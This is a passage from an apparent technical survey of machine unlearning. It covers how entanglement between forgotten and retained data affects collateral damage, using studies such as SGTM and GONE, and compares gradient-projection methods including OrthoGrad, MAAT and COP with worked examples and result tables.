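The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate, but it also depends on the width $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is far too small, nearly all pairs of different points have a similarity close to 0, and if it is far too large, they all have a similarity close to 1. In both cases the measure barely responds to real differences between the distributions.

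The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto many random lines. On each line, it sorts the points in each set, pairs them in order, and averages the squared gaps. It then averages the results across lines. In the example above, the pairs are (−1, −5) and (1, 5), so the average squared gap is 16. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a shift of length $\delta$ in a single direction adds $\delta^2/d$ on average, so the distance can be small even if one direction separates the sets perfectly.

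Examples can also be separated without being orthogonal. A forget example at (2, 0) and a retained one at (1, 0) are apart, but their cosine is 1 and an update for one strongly affects the other. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this mismatch for pairs of examples, because the squared distance between them is then $2 - 2\cos\theta$. But none of the four measures accounts for the outputs that unlearning requires or the margins of the retained answers.

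### Entanglement and difficulty in image classifiers

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, introduced the entanglement score and tested whether it predicts how hard unlearning is. They ranked training images by how far their representations were from the average of all the training data, then took three forget sets of 3,000 images each from different parts of the ranking. The furthest images formed the least entangled set. On CIFAR-10, the sets' scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

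Their main measure, called tug-of-war (ToW), compares the unlearned model's accuracy with that of a retrained one. With $\Delta_f$, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_t$ for the absolute differences on the forget, retain and test data,

$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t),$$

so a perfect match scores 1. Every method scored lower on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. On CIFAR-10, retain-set fine-tuning fell only from 0.95 to 0.91, while random labelling fell from 0.77 to 0.44.

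But the score also fell from 0.94 to 0.76 for the original model, which had undergone no unlearning. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, it fell from 0.93 to 0.33 with one network design. These drops occurred because the sets differed in how much there was to remove. The original CIFAR-10 model classified all three forget sets perfectly, whereas the retrained model's accuracy fell from 95% on the least entangled set to 77% on the most entangled. Memorisation, measured by how much a model's accuracy on an image depends on having trained on it, rose with entanglement.

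Accuracy on the retain set is the part of the score relevant to collateral damage. It was almost exactly 100% for every retrained model, and the table shows it for several unlearned models.

| Data and method | Low entanglement | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient ascent | 99.9% | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 95.4% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 91.4% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
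| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet), gradient ascent | 98.9% | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet), SalUn | 100.0% | 86.8% | 82.4% |

SalUn applies random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling methods do badly at high entanglement because a forget image pulls its retained neighbours towards the same wrong class. The Tiny-ImageNet figures fit this explanation. But on CIFAR-10, SalUn lost no accuracy on the retain set at high entanglement. Its ToW score was low because it forgot too much: its accuracy on the forget set was 41%, compared with 77% after retraining.

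These comparisons also mix different amounts of forgetting, because the researchers tuned every method separately for each forget set. Retain accuracy can look perfect even when the model has some damage. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet, NegGrad+, which trains on the retain set during removal, kept almost 100% retain accuracy at all three entanglement levels. But at high entanglement, its test accuracy was about three points below the retrained model's.

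The entanglement score is hard to interpret across different kinds of forget set. When Zhao and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 images by memorisation instead, the sets with low, medium and high memorisation had scores of about 21,000, 33,000 and 15,000. The most memorised set was the least entangled of the three, but it was the hardest for most methods to unlearn. All three scores were far above the 1,612 that counted as high in the first experiment.

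On CIFAR-10, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) fell from 0.052 to 0.028 as entanglement rose, which was clearly consistent with the entanglement score. On CIFAR-100 the order was also right, but MMD changed by less than 0.1% while the entanglement score quadrupled. The study gave later researchers a useful hypothesis and a way to measure entanglement, but it did not isolate the effect of entanglement on retained knowledge.

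### Retained facts in language models

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) removed individual facts from language models in *GONE*. The facts came mainly from Wikidata, a public database that records them as links between entities. For each removed fact, the retained facts were about the same entity but had to be more than three links from the removed answer. For example, a model that must forget Einstein's Nobel Prize could be asked about his birthplace, but not about other prizes.

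The cosines between the representations of retained and removed facts averaged 0.55, and only 1.6% were above 0.8. After unlearning, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.85 on the quarter of retained facts least similar to the removed ones (mean cosine 0.48) and 0.75 on the most similar quarter (mean cosine 0.61).

This ten-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Dahal and colleagues don't give each quarter's probabilities from before unlearning, so the model may have known the most similar facts less well to begin with. The overall average for Llama-3-8B fell from 0.916 to 0.852 with their own unlearning method. If the quarters come from the same run, the two middle ones must average about 0.90, higher than either extreme, so damage would not rise steadily with similarity. But the narrow range of cosines could hide a stronger relationship, since the selection rule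 excluded the facts most closely linked to the target.

Dahal and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect damage nearby. Suppose an update $\Delta\theta$ moves the representation $z_i$ of a removed fact by $\Delta z_i$. To a first approximation, the representation $z_j$ of another fact must move by at least

$$\|\Delta z_j\| \ge \|\Delta z_i\| - L\,\|z_j-z_i\|\,\|\Delta\theta\| ,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly sensitivity to the weights changes from one input to another. If the target moves by 1 and $L\|\Delta\theta\|$ is 2, a fact at a distance of 0.2 must move by at least 0.6. At distances of 0.5 or more, the formula gives no information. It explains why close facts can't stay still under an unconstrained update, but it gives no guarantee that distant facts are safe, although the paper uses it that way.

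The same unlearning method did much more damage on RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about real-world entities that does not filter neighbouring facts in this way. The score on RWKU's neighbouring questions fell from 90.7 to 57.7 out of 100, while the equivalent score for Llama-3-8B on the separated facts in GONE fell only from 72.8 to 69.8. Dahal and colleagues attribute the loss on RWKU to neighbours entangled with the target, but neighbouring facts also had less protection during training because the retain data came from general tests of ability.

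Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, compared retained examples' distance from the forget set with the change in a model's answers. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text's word sequence appears in another. The answers' similarity to the original answers fell more for retained examples closer to the forget set.

Their distance, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the shape of the forget set into account:

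$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x-\mu_f)^\top \Sigma_f^{-1}(h_x-\mu_f)} .$$

The vector $h_x$ is the example's representation, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_f$ describes how much the forget set varies in each direction. Suppose the forget set has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. An example 10 units from the average is at a distance of 1 if the shift is along the first axis and 10 if it is along the second.

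This distance separated forget and retained examples better than Euclidean or cosine distance did. That comparison doesn't show which measure best predicts damage, since a measure can separate the two sets perfectly and still be poor at ranking the retained examples by damage. The distance's stability during unlearning is more useful for prediction. In a test on part of RWKU, the distances changed by 1.1% on average, and the ranking of examples stayed almost the same (correlation 0.998). Xu and colleagues could therefore measure them once, before unlearning, and training more often on the closest retained examples improved retention.

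### Ripples across related topics

A set of retained facts covers only part of what a model knows. The ripple-effect benchmark by Rinberg and colleagues, which found the largest losses near hazardous biology, turns damage into a function of distance. For a removed topic $c$, the ripple effect at distance $x$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta_0,c') - U(\theta_u,c')\big] ,$$

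where $U$ is the share of questions about topic $c'$ that the model answers correctly. Earlier tests of the same unlearned models had used MMLU and found very little loss. MMLU covers so many subjects that severe damage in one area barely changes the total.

Rinberg and colleagues measured distance by the cosine between text embeddings and by an article's rank in a search for the target topic. Rank is easy to read, but the same rank can indicate different degrees of relatedness for different topics. The 400th article for influenza may still be closely related, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off topic. Words with several meanings also cause errors. The nearest article to the herbicide Agent Orange was about an album of the same name.

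Human raters agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when comparing one of the ten nearest topics with a distant one, but only at chance level when both topics were distant. The broad contrast between near and distant topics is therefore meaningful, but small differences at the far end of the curve are not.

Some of the apparent damage far from a removed topic is probably local damage from a different one. Each method removed all the hazardous topics from the model together, and a question far from one topic, such as anthrax, may be close to another, such as smallpox. On average, each question appears at nearly eight different points in the data.

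The curves also depend on when unlearning stops. With RMU, accuracy fell steadily over eight saved versions of the model. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, accuracy dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. Methods that removed more knowledge near the target also tended to cause larger losses further away, so a method can appear to cause less collateral damage only because it removed less.

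The similar curves across base models are only limited evidence that a model's own representations matter little, because Rinberg and colleagues repeated ELM on three further models but RMU on only one of them. All of these models also had ordinary training on broadly similar text, so they may have had similar degrees of entanglement.

Another way to look for side effects is to compare a model's outputs before and after unlearning, without choosing related topics in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies this method to a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. It found almost no differences on questions about personality or common misconceptions. On prompts that asked for text about particular people and other entities, the unlearned model left more answers incomplete and made more factual errors. The effect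 was mild, with a maximum AUC of 0.644, where 0.5 means no detectable difference, but it shows that damage can depend on the type of prompt as well as the subject.

### Changing the entanglement of a model

All of these studies use existing models as they are. Facts close to a target may also be rarer, harder or less well learned, so we can't tell from a correlation whether entanglement or one of these other properties causes the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model, training six language models that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees.

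To do this they used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which changes how a model learns from different texts:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for biology. Here it was one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the rest of the layer.
2. For an article labelled as biology, the whole network makes its predictions as usual. The procedure then sets the gradients of all the unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from the article.
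3. For a random 10% of the other articles, the procedure sets the reserved weights to zero while the network makes its predictions. The rest of the network has to manage without them, and only the rest learns.
4. For the remaining 90% of the other articles, all the weights learn as usual.

Articles on medicine or chemistry contain unlabelled biology. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, they tend to learn this material too, an effect known as absorption.

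Each model had 254 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Biology articles, which later served as the forget set, made up 3.7% of the text. The models used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps and ordinary training before that. Mixing SGTM steps with ordinary steps throughout training would have separated biology substantially even at low percentages, because of absorption.

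Wybitul and colleagues checked the separation with VES, MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance. They averaged each text's last-layer activations and scaled the result to length 1. By all three measures, biology moved away from the retained topics as the share of SGTM steps rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models formed two groups of three. The distance between the retained topics and the topics adjacent to biology (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) also grew, but by a quarter to a third as much.

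#### Three unlearning methods at equal forgetting

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about the reserved weights.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) lowers the loss on retained text and raises it on biology text. It multiplies each biology token's loss by $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token. This directs more of the removal at tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.63.

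Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. Its loss uses no biology text. Training on the retained text preserves what that text covers, and the model gradually loses the rest.

The third method was RMU, which here acted on the activations at layer 7.

The researchers tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and stopped a run once its loss on biology rose slightly above that of a model trained without biology. They measured damage as the rise in loss on the retained topics and compared it at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the biology loss. With a rise of that size, the typical probability of the correct next token in a biology text has fallen by about a third.

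| Method | Retain cost in the most entangled model, relative to the most disentangled ones | Cost on adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as high, but very small in all models | No clear order |

The result is clearest for WGA. Its collateral damage fell into the same two groups as the measured entanglement, and was highest in the model with no SGTM at every level of forgetting. The damage showed no sign of peaking at intermediate entanglement. This agrees with the prediction from Hiratani's model that unlearning damage usually grows with feature overlap, although two groups of models are too few to show the curve in detail.

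The adjacent topics are a harder test because they are closest to biology and no method used them in training. Better protection by the retain data therefore can't explain the fourfold difference under WGA. With RMU, the losses on adjacent topics were too small for Wybitul and colleagues to tell whether they followed an order.

WDR may show a weaker effect because it doesn't target biology directly. If much of its collateral damage comes from changing weights regardless of their relevance to biology, separating biology from everything else can prevent only part of that damage.

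The model with 20% SGTM steps was an exception to the pattern under RMU. It was still among the entangled models by all three measures, but RMU harmed its retain performance about as little as in the disentangled group. The measures come from the last of 16 layers, whereas RMU works in the middle of the network, so they may miss the separation that matters for this method. The exception could also be due to chance, because Wybitul and colleagues trained only one model at each level, and their five seeds repeated the unlearning but not the original training.

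#### What else the training changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because SGTM alters the whole training procedure and may affect other properties of a model. The most obvious one is where the model stores its knowledge of biology, which SGTM deliberately concentrates in the reserved weights. Unlearning may have caused less collateral damage because its updates fell mostly on weights that other topics didn't need, even if separate representations made no difference by themselves.

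The same 0.4 rise in loss may also correspond to different shares of the models' biology knowledge, because the researchers measured it from each model's own starting loss, and those losses differed. A model that had learned less biology through its few reserved weights would have had less to remove.

Even with these reservations, this is the strongest evidence that entanglement contributes to collateral damage. The retained facts and the forget set were the same for every model, so differences in the difficulty or rarity of the facts can't explain the result. The experiment shows that a change in training that separates two domains also reduces the collateral damage from unlearning one of them later. To show that the representations alone are responsible, researchers would need models that store biology in the same places but differ in how much its representations overlap with those of other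 knowledge.

### Gradient masking as a removal method

SGTM can also remove knowledge without any later unlearning. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes the knowledge stored in them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed SGTM for this purpose in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It improves on gradient routing, an earlier method that also directs chosen data to chosen parts of a network. Wybitul and colleagues skipped the zeroing step because they wanted to test ordinary unlearning methods.

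The original form of gradient routing masks the gradients of activations in some layers. SGTM masks the gradients of the weights, which disturbs retained abilities less. It also keeps more information about the target out of the other weights when applied to every layer. In Shilov and colleagues' comparison, SGTM did better than the original on both forgetting and retention.

They also compared SGTM with filtering the training data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For any given loss on general or biology-adjacent text, SGTM produced a higher loss on biology than either filter. It also had a better trade-off than filtering when some articles were mislabeled. The likely reason is absorption. A biology article that a filter misses trains the whole network, but under SGTM much of what the model learns from that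 article can still end up in the reserved weights.

The model trained on weakly filtered data shows what retraining without the biology articles would produce. SGTM has a higher biology loss than that model, so it removes more biology knowledge than retraining would. This departs from exact unlearning, but it suits the removal of a dangerous capability, because a model can also learn biology from articles on medicine.

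The main drawback of SGTM is that the developer must choose the target before training. The method needs labels for the target domain and reserved space in every layer, and it can't help with an existing model or a later erasure request. A new target would require retraining. The unreserved weights also learn nothing from biology articles, so setting the reserved weights to zero discards any general knowledge of language or reasoning the model learned only from those articles.

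## Removing knowledge with updates that avoid retained directions

Developers can no longer use SGTM once a model has been trained, but they can still change the unlearning update. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would change the loss on retained data.

### Subtracting the harmful component

Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget and retain losses. Projection subtracts from $g_f$ its component along $g_r$:

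$$\bar g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r .$$

Gradient ascent then moves the weights by $+\eta\,\bar g_f$. This vector is orthogonal to $g_r$, so the retain loss stays the same to first order.

In the earlier two-weight example, $g_f = (3, -1)$ and $g_r = (1, 2)$. Their inner product is 1 and the squared length of $g_r$ is 5, so the component of $g_f$ along $g_r$ is $(0.2, 0.4)$. Subtracting it leaves $(2.8, -1.4)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, plain ascent raised the retain loss by 0.285. The projected step raises it by 0.167, all from curvature. The forget loss rises by 0.98 to first order, compared with 1 for plain ascent.

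Projection reduced forgetting only slightly here because the forget and retain gradients were nearly orthogonal. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, the projected step keeps a fraction $\sin^2\varphi$ of the first-order forgetting, which is 97% at 80°, 50% at 45° and 3% at 10°. Projection therefore reduces forgetting more when the forget and retain data interfere more strongly.

Smaller steps reduce the remaining harm from curvature. Each step causes harm proportional to $\eta^2$, so halving the step size quarters the harm per step. Covering the same distance then takes twice as many steps, so the total harm roughly halves. This works only if the developer recomputes the retain gradient at every step, because that gradient changes as the weights move.

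The technique comes from research on learning several tasks. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal et al., 2026) describes two early methods for learning tasks in sequence. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (2020) stores gradients from earlier tasks and makes new updates orthogonal to them. Gradient Projection Memory (2021) stores the main directions of each layer's input activations instead. PCGrad (2020), a method for learning several tasks at once, adjusts the tasks' gradients when they conflict. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) describes how later work applied the same kind of projection to gradient ascent on a forget set.

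### Protecting the average retained example

The simplest version protects only the mean retain gradient. *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name for language models, which applies the projection only when the inner product $g_f\cdot g_r$ is positive. When it is negative, ascent on the forget loss already lowers the retain loss to first order, and projection would remove that benefit.

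MAAT's retain loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on retained data have moved from its original predictions. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the original weights, so its gradient is also zero and the projection cannot protect retained data during the first step. After that, the gradient is approximately a curvature matrix times the displacement so far. It therefore points in a direction in which updates have already begun to damage predictions on retained data, and the projection limits further movement in that direction.

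Yagnik and colleagues tested MAAT on 5WBench, a set of who, what, when, where and why questions. After unlearning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model left the fact out of 77.4% of its answers to forget questions and still included it in 71.6% of its answers to retain questions. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone gave the same forgetting rate but only 35.2% retention. MAAT also prunes some of the trained weights, subtracts others and then repairs the model, so these figures don't show how much the projection contributed.

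Protecting the mean retain gradient is least reliable in a well-trained model, where that gradient is small, partly because the gradients of different examples cancel. Projection removes one full direction regardless of the gradient's length, but when a developer estimates a small gradient from a few examples, its direction may be mostly sampling noise.

Even when an update avoids the exact mean retain gradient, it can raise the loss on individual retained examples. Suppose two retained examples have gradients $(1, 0.1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.1, 0)$, and the forget gradient is $(1, 1, 1)$. The mean retain gradient is $(0, 0.1, 0)$, and projecting its direction out of the forget gradient leaves $(1, 0, 1)$. A step of 0.1 along this vector raises the first example's loss by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.1, so the average loss doesn't change.

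### Protecting each example separately

Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, avoid this cancellation with a method called OrthoGrad. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every example in a retain batch, finds an orthonormal basis $q_1, \dots, q_k$ for the space they span, and subtracts the forget gradient's component along each basis vector:

$$\bar g_f = g_f - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(g_f\cdot q_i)\,q_i .$$

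In the three-weight example, this leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, and neither retained loss changes to first order. The stricter protection reduces the first-order rise in the forget loss from 0.2 to 0.1.

A large network can change its weights while keeping the loss constant on many retained examples. With $d$ weights and $N$ retained examples whose gradients are linearly independent, the weights that keep every retained loss constant form a surface with $d - N$ dimensions. In principle, unlearning could move along this surface without changing the loss on any of the $N$ examples. But OrthoGrad protects only the current batch at each step, and examples outside it benefit only if their gradients lie close to the subspace spanned by the batch's gradients.

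The full method has two other parts. It changes only LoRA weights, and it mixes the projected forget gradient with ordinary training on the retain batch. Shamsian and colleagues tested the parts separately on Whisper-Tiny, a speech recognition model that had to stop transcribing one speaker. The retain set was a random 10% of the other training data. The table gives word error rates in per cent, averaged over five choices of speaker. A successful method has a high error rate on new recordings of the forgotten speaker and a low one on the test set.

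| Method | Forgotten speaker | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Projection, mean gradient | 64.3 | 29.4 |
| Projection, each example | 96.4 | 26.9 |
| Mean gradient with LoRA | 63.3 | 41.2 |
| Each example with LoRA | 81.2 | 16.4 |
| Full OrthoGrad | 98.5 | 14.0 |

Without LoRA, the two projections had similar average test errors, but the error varied much more across speakers with the mean gradient (a standard deviation of 14.1 points) than with separate gradients (0.6 points). Adding LoRA greatly reduced the test error, but only with separate gradients. For comparison, the test error was 85.9% for NegGrad+, which uses no projection, and 32.5% for GDR-GMA, an earlier method that projects average gradients.

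OrthoGrad's advantage was smaller on ImageNet photographs. With 5,000 random images to forget and 10,000 to retain, Shamsian and colleagues stopped each method once accuracy on the forget images fell to about the original model's test accuracy. For a vision transformer, OrthoGrad reduced forget accuracy from 94.3% to 81.0% and test accuracy from 81.1% to 78.2%, while GDR-GMA ended with a test accuracy of 75.5%. When the task was to forget a whole class, OrthoGrad did slightly worse than SSD, which uses no projection and weakens the weights most closely tied to the forget set. Both removed the class almost completely, and test accuracy was 80.9% with SSD and 80.7% with OrthoGrad. On a ResNet-18, SSD's lead was about two points.

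Another test used a substitute retain set, as a developer without the original training data would have to do. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, but the retain images came from the same classes in ImageNet. OrthoGrad lowered forget accuracy from 96.1% to 81.0% and test accuracy from 82.0% to 68.4%. Fine-tuning on the substitute images with no forget term gave similar accuracies of 78.6% and 67.8%. Much of the change under OrthoGrad may therefore come from training on the substitute images.

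Separate gradients also take more computation. On the vision transformer, removing random images took OrthoGrad 2,657 seconds and GDR-GMA 1,105.

### Making the gradients orthogonal

A projection corrects the step at the current weights. UNO, the method of Mandal and Gottwald, instead trains on the retained data with a penalty on alignment between the forget and retain gradients. This moves the weights towards a region where the two gradients are nearly orthogonal, so that training on the retained data doesn't also teach the model the forget data. Because the penalty depends on gradients, its gradient involves second derivatives. A variant, UNO-S, alternates these penalized steps with projected steps that lower the retain loss in directions orthogonal to the forget gradient.

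In image generators, both versions of UNO unlearned orders of magnitude faster than earlier gradient projection. The penalty is soft, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular step leaves the retain loss unchanged. How thoroughly UNO removed knowledge depended on the data. A generator that had unlearned an MNIST digit relearned it more slowly than a model retrained without that digit, but one that had unlearned part of a collection of celebrity faces relearned that part faster than the retrained model. The faster relearning suggests that the generator had kept some information about the faces.

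### Matching the projection to the optimiser

Adam's rescaling of each component can undo the orthogonality that these projections create. If Adam leaves the first component of the two-weight example unchanged and divides the second by 4, the projected gradient $(2.8, -1.4)$ becomes a step of $(2.8, -0.35)$. The inner product of this step with $g_r$ is 2.1. It would have been 2.5 without projection, so the projection prevents only 16% of the first-order harm.

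The remedy is to include the rescaling in the projection. If the matrix $D$ holds the factors by which Adam multiplies each component, then

$$\bar g_f = g_f - \frac{g_r^\top D\,g_f}{g_r^\top D\,g_r}\,g_r .$$

In the example this gives $(1.75, -3.5)$, which Adam turns into $(1.75, -0.875)$. That step is orthogonal to $g_r$.

In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. Their method adds to existing unlearning methods and protects a small set of retain directions in the last layers of the network. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors, with eight unlearning methods, three Llama models and three sizes of forget set. Their main metric, extraction strength, measures how easily the model reproduces the original answers. It should be low for forgotten authors and high for retained ones.

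The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model on the task of forgetting 5% of the authors. SimNPO is a version of NPO without a reference model, and UNDIAL trains a model on adjusted versions of its own predictions.

| Method | Forgotten authors, without and with projection | Retained authors, without and with projection |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.247 → 0.109 | 0.607 → 0.798 |
| UNDIAL | 0.047 → 0.042 | 0.324 → 0.764 |
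| NPO | 0.060 → 0.063 | 0.145 → 0.133 |

Before unlearning, the scores were 0.887 for the authors to be forgotten and 0.846 for those to be retained. Projection improved retention in 66 of the 72 combinations. It improved forgetting in 38, left it unchanged in 13 and made it worse in 21.

The theory predicts the gains in retention but not the gains in forgetting. To first order, removing a component of the forget gradient can only slow forgetting at a given step, so any improvement in forgetting must build up over many steps or come from another part of the procedure.

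Two details make it hard to credit the optimiser-based geometry. An Adam step leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order if the inner product weights each component by $1/\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. Zhou and colleagues give this weighting in one experiment, but their description of the algorithm uses $1/v$. An optional step also restores removed components along which the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs, on the grounds that they lower the retain loss. They would if the algorithm ascended the forget loss, but it descends a forget objective, so they raise the retain loss.

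The experiments suggest that the choice of geometry matters less than projection itself. For SimNPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary projection lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.39 to 0.21, and the optimiser-based version lowered it to 0.17, with retention scores of 0.76 and 0.78 respectively. On the smallest model, protecting one direction in each weight matrix gave the same forgetting score as protecting 32, and almost the same general performance. This seems to conflict with the large benefit of separate gradients in Whisper, but the comparison did not include extraction strength on retained authors, where a difference would be most likely to appear.

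Zhou and colleagues also use a KL divergence as the retain loss when they choose directions to protect, which gives no useful gradient at the original weights. They estimate the directions from small batches and note that the remaining first-order harm depends on the angle between the true and estimated subspaces. If a retain gradient lies 10° outside the estimated subspace, the harm can reach $\sin 10°$, or 17%, of its maximum.

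In their test on the computer security questions from WMDP, projection can bring back knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. The original model answered 44.5% of these questions correctly and scored 58.5% on MMLU. WGA reduced WMDP accuracy to 24.6%, about the level of guessing among four options, but MMLU also fell to 25.5%. Adding projection to WGA raised MMLU to 55.0%, but it also raised WMDP accuracy to 38.2%. For a simpler method that combines ascent and descent, projection helped slightly on both measures: WMDP accuracy fell from 24.2% to 23.8%, and MMLU rose from 47.7% to 49.4%.

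### Protecting activations

Loss gradients depend on a model's current errors, so they carry little information about examples the model already answers well. Activations don't have this problem. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, any update $\Delta W$ that satisfies $\Delta W x = 0$ leaves the layer's output for that input unchanged, however large the update is.

The gradient of any loss with respect to $W$ is a sum of terms $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the loss's derivative with respect to the layer's output, so retained directions can be removed by projecting the inputs. For example, if the forget input is $(1, 1, 0)$ and all retained inputs lie along $(1, 0, 0)$, removing the retained direction leaves $(0, 1, 0)$. An update built from this vector changes the output for the forget input but not for the retained ones. If other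 retained inputs lie along $(0, 1, 0)$, removing that direction too leaves the zero vector, and the update is zero.

Feng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *FG-OrIU*, use this approach to remove classes from image models one request at a time. In each layer, they find the main activation directions for the classes to forget and for those to retain. They describe a gradient that first keeps only the part inside the forget subspace and then loses the part inside the retain subspace:

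$$\bar G = G\,P_f\,(I - P_r),$$

where $G$ is the layer's gradient and $P_f$ and $P_r$ project onto the two subspaces. (Their printed formula subtracts both unwanted parts from the original gradient, which would not leave retained inputs unchanged.) Additional loss terms push the features of forgotten classes out of their old subspace and keep those of retained classes in theirs.

If the forget subspace lies entirely inside the retain subspace, $\bar G$ is zero. Feng and colleagues handle overlap by removing from the retain subspace, at each request, the directions it shares with the forgotten classes. This allows unlearning to continue, but it no longer protects the features that retained classes share with the forgotten ones, which are the features most at risk.

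### Protecting earlier removals

A developer who receives deletion requests over months also has to protect earlier removals, because a later update can bring back the removed knowledge or damage the model further along the same directions. Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), by Belieni and colleagues, stores the main activation directions of each completed forget set and removes those directions from all later updates. The developer can then discard the forget data.

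COP also projects the gradient of the retain loss, because ordinary retain training could restore forgotten material. If every layer input for an earlier forget example lies in the stored subspace, and training changes only weight matrices whose gradients are projected, then later steps of any size leave the model's output on that example unchanged.

The experiments used five unlearning requests in a row. Each TOFU request covered two authors, and each RWKU request covered four real people whom the model knew from pretraining. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after the fifth request. Forget ROUGE measures how closely the model's answers match the answers it was meant to forget, so it should be low. Utility combines several scores on retained and general knowledge.

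| Benchmark and method | Forget ROUGE, without and with COP | Utility, without and with COP |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, gradient ascent | 0.07 → 0.38 | 0.224 → 0.566 |
| TOFU, NPO | 0.21 → 0.33 | 0.456 → 0.571 |
| TOFU, SimNPO | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.554 → 0.600 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.12 → 0.04 | 0.603 → 0.605 |
| RWKU, SimNPO | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.620 → 0.720 |

The original model had a forget ROUGE of 0.93 and a utility of 0.667 on TOFU, and 0.72 and 0.497 on RWKU. Utility on RWKU rose above its original level because the retain training included some of the same kind of questions used to measure utility.

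COP helps most where repeated unlearning would otherwise ruin the model. Gradient ascent has a very low forget ROUGE on TOFU because the model has lost most of its other abilities too. With SimNPO, COP preserved more utility with almost no loss of forgetting, but with NPO on TOFU, part of the gain in utility came with weaker forgetting.

The projection protects the activations of forgotten people, but performance on retained people also improves. Belieni and colleagues attribute this to the projection keeping damage from accumulating over successive deletions. Questions about different people probably also produce similar activations, so protecting the activations of forgotten people would partly protect those of retained people.

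The same overlap would limit later deletions. Each request adds up to 256 protected directions per layer, so eight requests could use up all the directions in a layer with 2,048 inputs. Storing fewer directions leaves more room for later requests but lets their updates alter earlier removals. The exact guarantee did not apply in the experiments, because COP stored only the main directions and the optimiser rescaled the updates after projection. The experiments also used a single random seed and did not test how easily the model could relearn the deleted facts.

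### When no update meets both requirements

Chen and colleagues work out when a single step can't achieve a chosen amount of forgetting without raising the average retain loss. They require the forget loss to rise by at least $Q$ to first order and limit the step's length to $R$. A step straight along $g_f$ gives the largest possible rise, $R\|g_f\|$, so

$$q = \frac{Q}{R\,\|g_f\|}$$

is the fraction of that maximum that the developer demands.

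If the gradients are less than 90° apart, the projected direction $\bar g_f$ gives the most forgetting of any step that doesn't raise the retain loss to first order. A step of length $R$ along it achieves a fraction $\sin\varphi$ of the maximum. Both requirements can therefore hold only if $\sin\varphi \ge q$. In terms of the inner product $\kappa = g_r\cdot g_f$, which Chen and colleagues use as their measure of hardness, harm is unavoidable when

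$$\kappa > \kappa_2 = \|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|\,\sqrt{1-q^2} .$$

At the other extreme, ordinary training on the retain data already causes enough forgetting when $\kappa \le \kappa_1 = -q\,\|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|$. When $\kappa$ is between the two thresholds, a suitable mix of forget training and retain training satisfies both requirements.

Above $\kappa_1$, the smallest achievable change in the retain loss is

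$$R\,\|g_r\|\,\big(q\cos\varphi - \sqrt{1-q^2}\,\sin\varphi\big).$$

The table gives the bracket for two levels of demand. A negative value means that the retain loss can fall.

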